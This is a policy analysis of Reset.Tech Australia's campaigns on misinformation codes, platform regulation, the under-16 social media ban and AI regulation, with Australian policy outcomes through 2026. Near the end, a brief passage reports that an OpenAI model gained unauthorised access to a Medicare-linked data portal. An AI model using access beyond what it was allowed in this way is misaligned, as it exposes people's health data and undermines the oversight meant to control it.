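They also checked whether the platforms acted against posts they should have left alone. They followed 800 posts tagged #VoteYes or #VoteNo for four weeks and estimated that Facebook had wrongly acted against 0.25% of them and X against 2%. Both figures are probably too high, because users also delete their own posts. The check was sensible because critics often accuse campaigners against disinformation of wanting to silence one side.

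The experiment on recommender systems used six fake accounts, too few to support strong conclusions. Three drifted towards "No" material, two towards "Yes" and one towards neither. Farthing and Dawkins describe the accounts in one place as trained on neutral news and in another as trained to receive "Yes" or "No" content. If the second description is right, one-sided feeds were to be expected.

### The complaint against X

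Three weeks before the vote, X removed the option for Australian users to report false political posts, though its rules still banned electoral misinformation. The code requires signatories to let users report material that breaks their policies. Reset.Tech Australia wrote to X, got no answer and complained to DIGI on 4 October.

DIGI accepted the complaint the next day and gave X until 10 October to resolve it. X ignored the deadline. The committee met on 13 November, a month after the referendum, and on 27 November X lost its status as a signatory. All the committee's members were independent of DIGI and the signatories, according to UTS (2023), a University of Technology Sydney analysis. iTnews reported in *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* that the ruling covered only the missing reporting tool, not any content on X. In a statement quoted in B&T's *Disinformation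 Regulation Called For After X Kicked Out Of Social Self-Reg Code*, the committee called X's refusal to engage "disappointing and irresponsible".

Reset.Tech Australia had won, but expulsion was the code's heaviest penalty and it released X from every obligation under the code. UTS (2024) pointed out that this left X subject to no rules on misinformation in Australia. Meanwhile, users in the EU, where the DSA applied, had a new option for reporting posts that harmed elections. This episode is the group's best evidence against voluntary codes because it doesn't depend on sample sizes or on how misinformation is defined.

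### The complaint against Meta

The second case concerned Meta's statement in its 2023 transparency report that it put a warning label on "content found to be false by third-party fact-checking organisations". Reset.Tech Australia collected 152 Facebook posts repeating claims from 17 fact-checks. All four experts on a panel agreed that each post contained one of the false claims. The researchers reported all the posts, and Facebook labelled 8% of them within four weeks.

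Meta explained that it labels only the item a fact-checker has reviewed and near-identical copies, not every post that makes the same claim. It called its sentence "both accurate and complete". The pollster YouGov then asked 1,005 Australians what a similar sentence meant. Forty-four per cent thought all content containing the falsehood would get a label, and 35% chose Meta's narrower reading.

The committee dismissed the complaint in April 2024. DIGI's rules count a transparency report as a breach only if it contains "materially false" information, and the committee found "no convincing evidence" of false statements, according to InnovationAus' *Meta’s industry body dismisses complaint against Meta*. The committee also said that Meta had made a "fair and reasonable offer" to say more in its next report, and that the complainants had refused it. Reset Tech Australia replied in its *Statement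 on our complaint against Meta* that Meta had offered only a few sentences of explanation, without the data the group had asked for or a public correction. The group amended this statement after DIGI asked it to make clear that the committee was independent.

Criticism is better aimed at the test the committee had to apply than at its decision, which follows from that test. Meta's sentence is true on one reasonable reading, and nobody showed that Meta had invented anything.

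### True but misleading

Reset.Tech Australia's *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Needs More Than Industry Drafted Codes*, a legal briefing from September 2024, develops that criticism. Australian consumer law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct by businesses. Courts judge a statement by the impression it would give its likely readers, so a literally true statement can break the law, even if the company meant no harm. Under the code, the only test is whether the statement was false. A transparency report could therefore satisfy the code and still be unlawful.

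No court has ruled on Meta's wording, and a claimant would face difficulties. The law covers conduct "in trade or commerce", and Meta could argue that a report written for a voluntary code is not commercial. It could also argue that such reports are read mostly by officials and researchers, who would understand the wording better than the public does. The poll would help a claimant answer this second argument only if ordinary users are the relevant audience.

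The briefing's practical complaints are easier to accept. The code's independent reviewers check only claims they can verify from public information. Complainants must prove a claim false without access to the company's data, and they risk being sued over how they collect their own. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, had concluded in 2023 that the reports were "not working to provide transparency".

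DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) gives the industry's position, citing investment in AI tools that look for false material, new partnerships, and labels for AI-generated content during elections. A list of these activities doesn't show how much misinformation the companies miss.

### Five elements, applied to a scam

In November 2024 Reset.Tech Australia set out its alternative in *5 Necessary Elements for Digital Platform Regulation*, which borrows much from the DSA. Suppose that a faked video of a well-known banker appears in a Facebook ad and recommends a bogus investment. The proposal would work roughly as follows, though the particular safeguards are only illustrations:

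1. **Duty of care.** The platform would owe its Australian users a single, general duty. It could not defend itself by saying that no rule mentioned faked videos of bankers.
2. **Risk assessment.** It would have to examine how its systems help scammers, from the ease of opening an advertising account to the trade in personal data. In earlier research the group found companies selling data on people who had probably used toll roads, which a scammer could use to send fake toll demands.
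3. **Mitigation.** It would have to take reasonable steps against each risk, perhaps by verifying financial advertisers and holding back a new account's first ads for a human check.
4. **Transparency.** There would be five sources of information: the risk assessment itself, a yearly report with figures the regulator prescribes, an independent audit, public databases of ads and moderation decisions, and access to data for researchers. Outsiders could then compare the number of scam ads found with the number the company says it blocked.
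5. **Enforcement.** A regulator could demand better safeguards and impose fines. In a submission four months earlier, the group had also wanted a power to switch off a service as a last resort.

The fifth element matters because platforms earn money from scam ads. *Meta gorges on scam victim profits* (2025), an opinion piece by the consumer group Consumer Action, cites internal documents in which Meta projected that a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from scams. Meta has called the estimate rough and too broad.

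Farthing urged the government not to follow Britain in breaking the general duty into smaller ones. The argument against this view is that a narrow law specifies exactly what a company must do. Australia passed one for scams in early 2025, covering banks, telephone companies and platforms. But specific laws can also be slow to take effect, and Consumer Action was still complaining about the delay to this one that November.

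In July 2025 the group revised its proposal with help from lawyers and reworked the duty of care "to address constitutional concerns". Its announcement did not specify the concerns, but two seem likely under Australian law. The federal parliament can legislate only on subjects listed in the constitution, which include communications services and corporations but not public safety in general. The High Court also protects political communication, so a law that restricts it must have a legitimate aim and be proportionate. A duty to prevent scams should pass that test easily, but a duty to prevent harm to society from political falsehoods would be much more open to challenge. Limiting the duty to defined risks would make it easier to defend in court, but it would cover fewer harms.

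### The argument over under-16s

By the time the five elements appeared, Australian politicians had turned to a simpler idea, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Farthing had argued against it in July 2024. The argument was that a ban leaves the product unchanged, so teenagers meet the same dangers when they turn 16 and the company has no reason to redesign anything. Farthing wrote that Australians put fences around swimming pools and seat belts in cars rather than banning teenagers from either.

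Farthing also raised practical objections. A ban defined by what an app does might cover YouTube tutorials or family messages. Software that estimates age from a face could be wrong by about a year and a half, a large error for a 14-year-old. And in the American states that had passed such laws, parents could usually give consent, which shifted the argument from lawmakers to families.

Supporters of the ban, including parents' campaigners, News Corp's newspapers and several state premiers, argued that keeping a 13-year-old off Instagram cuts the child off from classmates who are all on it, so few families manage it alone. A common age limit, they said, would remove that pressure. They also argued that children could not wait years for new design rules to take effect. The law Parliament passed in November 2024 addresses one of Farthing's objections, because it has no exception for parental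 consent and fines companies rather than families.

The comparison with cars also helps the supporters, because Australia requires seat belts and sets a minimum driving age. The two policies are compatible, as Reset.Tech Australia's later call for product-safety rules implied. The group's strongest point was that a government may feel less need to take on the harder reform after passing a popular ban.

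### What became of the reforms

The government's misinformation bill would have given ACMA power to enforce industry codes and, as a last resort, to write its own standard. Reset.Tech Australia, campaigning alongside the Human Rights Law Centre, supported stronger powers, but its main request was for ACMA to write a standard immediately. ACMA had also sought more powers. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate, where opponents feared it would restrict free speech. That left DIGI's code as the only instrument on misinformation in Australia, according to UTS (2025). Weeks later Meta told the online safety regulator that it would end its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, according to emails released by eSafety (2025).

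The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, promised a duty of care in November 2024, and a year later the government was still consulting on its design. Reset.Tech Australia had been calling for one for more than two years. Its *Transparency Report 2024* lists its research, submissions and evidence to a parliamentary committee, though the group said it was not publishing the list to claim credit. Children's, consumer and human rights organisations had endorsed its joint briefing on the subject, and Britain already had a law that Australia could copy. The group can fairly claim to have helped bring the idea to Canberra, but there is no evidence that it changed the minister's mind.

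The ban on users below the age limit took effect on 10 December 2025. It was a defeat for Reset.Tech Australia and for the more than 100 Australian academics who signed the Australian Child Rights Taskforce's open letter against it.

Reset.Tech Australia came closest to getting what it wanted with the Children's Online Privacy Code. It had called for a children's data code in April 2021 and opposed the plan to let industry draft it. The privacy law of November 2024 required the Information Commissioner, a public regulator, to write the code by 10 December 2026. The group then polled 1,624 teenagers and held workshops on what the code should contain, including a ban on using children's data for targeted advertising. But ministers had promised privacy rules for children as early as March 2019, before the group's first known work, and a coalition of children's organisations campaigned for the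 code with it. The group therefore most plausibly influenced the choice of who writes the code, because it had spent three years collecting evidence on that question.

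## What Reset Tech asks of AI regulation

Reset Tech's clearest proposals on AI come from its Australian affiliate, which wrote two papers on the subject. The first was a response to a 2023 government consultation, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia". The second, from 2025, is a survey of risks.

### The 2023 submission

Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) asked for AI rules that a public regulator writes and enforces. The group's distrust of industry codes came from its work on social media, and one of its two main examples was the disinformation code. The other was a set of online safety codes that industry had drafted for eSafety, the online safety regulator. eSafety sent back the first drafts, accepted six on the second attempt, finally rejected two, and began writing those two codes itself.

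The group argued that people come to harm while everyone waits for industry drafts to fail. Small companies also lack the staff to write public policy, so they depend on the large platforms to do it. These points support having a regulator write the rules. But the group also claimed that industry codes protect people no better than having no regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the six enforceable codes eSafety had accepted.

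Reset Tech also asked for the precautionary principle, under which a regulator may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. One application was a duty to terminate an AI system once people can no longer control it effectively. The group gave this idea only two sentences and didn't explain who would decide that people had lost control.

The group also wanted developers to disclose where their training data come from. It argued that companies often collect children's data without proper consent, and that restricting the finished model's output does not undo that. It suggested that a model might count as high-risk or unacceptable by default if its makers could neither show consent nor pass a "fair and reasonable use" test. Unless regulators applied that test generously, the default would apply to most large language models, because their developers gathered text from across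 the web. A homework helper and a medical system could then be in the same category, which would give regulators little help in judging which was more dangerous.

The group wanted people to be able to refuse AI that uses their data, preferably through an opt-in. This choice suits a recommender system better than an automated decision about a welfare payment, because few applicants can risk losing the payment by refusing.

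The last request was to put children's best interests into AI law, since data about a child can affect decisions for decades. A baby monitor might detect a heart murmur, and an insurer might refuse cover sixty years later. The group also cited a British grading algorithm that marked down pupils from low-income areas in 2020, and a case in which Dutch authorities wrongly stopped child support payments to families after using ethnicity data to flag them. Governments ran both systems, which supports the group's case for applying the same transparency rules to public bodies and companies.

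### Who decides what is high-risk

The consultation also asked about a risk-based approach, in which the demands on an AI system rise with the level of risk assigned to it. The group supported this approach and objected only to letting companies assign the level themselves with no regulator checking. Companies would then have "a perverse incentive" to choose a low rating, because they would have fewer safeguards to pay for. The group wanted legislators or regulators to write the criteria, place some uses in the high-risk category automatically and ban others outright. It wanted outside review of high-risk systems and perhaps medium-risk ones, whereas the government's draft template required review only for very high risks.

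The logic is sound, but the group gave no example of a company understating the risk of an AI system. Its evidence came from industries writing their own codes, which is a different task from applying a rule. Companies also have some reason to be careful, since a written "low-risk" rating will look bad in court if the product later injures somebody. They have less reason when the harm is hard to trace to one product.

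Official criteria would reduce the problem but not remove it, because companies would still apply them to their own systems. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, but a provider can still conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk if it documents why. Outside checks and penalties for false ratings probably matter more than who drafts the criteria.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body that also responded, argued that the government's risk levels would not match safeguards to the particular dangers of each use. This is a problem for Reset.Tech Australia too, because even an honest risk rating can lead to the wrong safeguards. The institute added that the proposal ignored new threats to public safety from the most capable models. *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), from ADM+S, a university research centre on automated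 decisions, offered "qualified support" and asked that unions and advocacy groups be given ways to help enforce the rules.

### A companion chatbot, rated and regulated

A company that sells a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, may exclude children in its terms of use but still have many users who are 14 or 15. This can be dangerous. UTS (2026) describes a Florida mother who alleged that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before his death by suicide.

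If the company rates its own risk, it can cite its age limit and leave children out of the assessment. It can test the bot for obscene or violent replies, find few and record a medium risk. It has no reason to count how many users are still talking to the bot at three in the morning, or to study how the bot replies when they try to leave. Every sentence in the assessment could be accurate, and the 2023 template would not have required an outsider to review it.

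Australia has since chosen a duty that a regulator enforces. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and it covers AI chatbots as well as games and apps, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to broaden its definition of harm to children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment covered chatbots built to seem emotionally close to a child, so that the child relies on them instead of other people.

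The chatbot company would still assess its own risks. According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, a law firm's analysis of the September draft, providers must identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks" and then take steps to reduce them. But a low risk rating would no longer be enough. eSafety could ask whether the company should have foreseen that teenagers would use the bot and come to depend on it, and whether it took reasonable steps, such as checking ages or limiting long sessions. The maximum penalty is 5% of global revenue. The Act is also meant to let people sue over harm from a platform's design (So 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

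The regulator would need the company's usage records to make such a case. The Act also exempts low-risk small businesses. The communications minister, Anika Wells, gave the easy example of a café's website, but a chatbot developer can also be small, and someone must then decide whether it is low-risk.

### Eight concerns

Reset.Tech Australia published *Breadth of AI Risks*, by the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, in February 2025. Alegre called it a "thought piece" on concerns that people often overlook, and gave each about a page. Most of the 53 footnotes cite news reports.

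| Concern | Main evidence offered | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Data centres use about 5% of the power on Australia's grid, and perhaps 15% by 2030 | The figures include data centres' other work |
| Corporate control of relationships | Suicides in Belgium and the United States after chatbot relationships | Serious cases, but no estimate of how common they are |
| Creative industries | Copyright lawsuits, the Hollywood strikes, over 500,000 Australian jobs | The number of jobs shows what is at stake, not what AI has destroyed |
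| Information | 19 closed scholarly journals, AI-written articles in a science magazine | A few examples from a very large field |
| Women and girls | In 2023, 98% of deepfake videos were sexual, and 99% of those showed women | One website's count, though Australian cases support it |
| Healthcare | The Theranos fraud, an app that claimed to detect infections from photographs | Theranos sold blood tests, not AI |
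| Automated injustice | Language models gave wrong legal answers at least 58% of the time | The study dates from 2024 and tested older models |
| Dependency | Studies of GPS users and students, the global IT outage of July 2024 | The outage came from a security software update, not AI |

Alegre is most convincing on women and girls, where the harm is direct and the victims are identifiable. Her page on the environment has more numbers, but some are loosely supported. She writes that a short conversation with ChatGPT can use half a litre of water, a thousand times as much as a Google search might, but gives no footnote for the comparison.

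Some of her best-known examples are analogies. The British Post Office scandal, which she uses under automated injustice, involved ordinary accounting software, but it is still a fair warning because the authorities trusted the software over hundreds of innocent people. Theranos mainly shows that investors can be fooled. Other statements are too sweeping, such as her claim that AI cannot analyse "anything that has not been done before", which was doubtful in 2025 and is wrong now.

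Alegre does not discuss loss of human control over AI, or the use of AI to cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack. She comes closest in a passage on cyberattacks against hospitals and transport. A short paper on overlooked topics can reasonably leave out a well-known one, but the group had raised loss of control in 2023, and an AI system acting without permission did more to change Australian policy in 2026 than any of the eight concerns.

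### The case against a separate AI law

The Australian Government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* had earlier suggested binding rules for developers and users of high-risk systems. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, opposed that course in August 2025. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommended that ministers look for gaps in existing law, amend that law where they could, and consider AI-specific regulation only "as a last resort". Dawson (2025) noted that the Commission wanted the guardrails put on hold until such a review had taken place. The Commission repeated the last-resort advice in December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*.

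The Commission feared that economy-wide AI rules would leave Australia "behind the curve". It expected AI to add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over ten years, but that estimate does not show how much of that gain a law would prevent.

Reset.Tech Australia had made the opposite economic argument in 2023, that businesses value predictable rules and the public more readily accepts technology that the law controls. It relied on a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, rather than on adoption figures. The government partly agrees. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter of the National AI Plan, says that uncertainty about liability can slow adoption. The government's remedy was to explain how existing laws apply, which the Commission could also support. The need for certainty is a reason for clear rules, but a new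 act with vague terms could add to the uncertainty.

The Gradient Institute (2025) replied more directly, accepting the Commission's approach for conventional technology but not for advanced AI. Advanced AI systems are general-purpose, and nobody can be sure how their capabilities will develop. A regulator responsible for medicines or banks might therefore see only part of the problem.

The disagreement with Reset.Tech Australia is smaller than it looks, since the group had also wanted to rely heavily on privacy and competition law. The Commission even recommended a "fair and reasonable" test for privacy law, though it also wanted to phase out the existing privacy principles.

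### What the government decided

At first the government's position was close to the Commission's. Under the National AI Plan it relied on existing laws and created an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

The Australian government changed course in July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI to draft national standards, with legislation due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. He claimed that standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors", the Augusta-Margaret River Times reported in *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, saw the plan as only more bureaucracy.

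Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* describes plans to make data centres pay for their grid connections and to require creators' consent before companies train AI on their work. These plans match two of Alegre's concerns, but both were already common complaints, and nothing connects the plans with the paper. Fraser (2026) noted that ministers also promised a framework for the government's own automated decisions. The group's 2023 examples had shown that one was needed.

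OpenAI then reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would have to assess risks. The law would be specific to AI but much narrower than the economy-wide rules that worried the Commission. Parliament has not yet passed it.

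Australia therefore has no general AI act in early December 2026. From 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026) points out in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that human review of the result does not exempt a decision. The rule gives people information but no right to refuse, so it falls short of the consent that Reset.Tech Australia wanted.

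The Digital Duty of Care Act is much closer to what the group wants. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency measures, research access to data and higher penalties among the bill's provisions, which resemble the group's five-element proposal. But UTS (2026) warned that the September draft was unlikely in practice to cover risks to elections or democracy, which the DSA covers and which Reset was created to address.

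Taylor considers even this law too broad and calls it "a blank check for political censorship". He has promised to repeal it after a win in 2028. The American ambassador objected that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and the Greens secured the 5% penalty instead of a maximum of A$109 million. Reset.Tech Australia's newest known publication came out a year before the draft bill, so there is little reason to credit the group with the final terms.

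### AI outside Australia

There is much less evidence of what the international organisation wants from AI law. Reset Tech's staff biographies list AI, digital advertising, children's safety and antitrust among the recent projects of Michael Enseki-Frank, a lawyer on its American team. A colleague, Zach Praiss, leads advocacy in the American states. The biographies show that Reset Tech works on AI but don't identify any AI bill it supports or opposes.

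Britain announced in February 2026 that it would make all AI chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act. Reset Tech campaigned for that Act, but its support for the original law does not show that it has a position on chatbots. AI is a small part of what Reset Tech and its Australian affiliate publish. Between July 2024 and August 2025, Alegre's paper was the only item about AI that Reset Tech Australia posted on its website.
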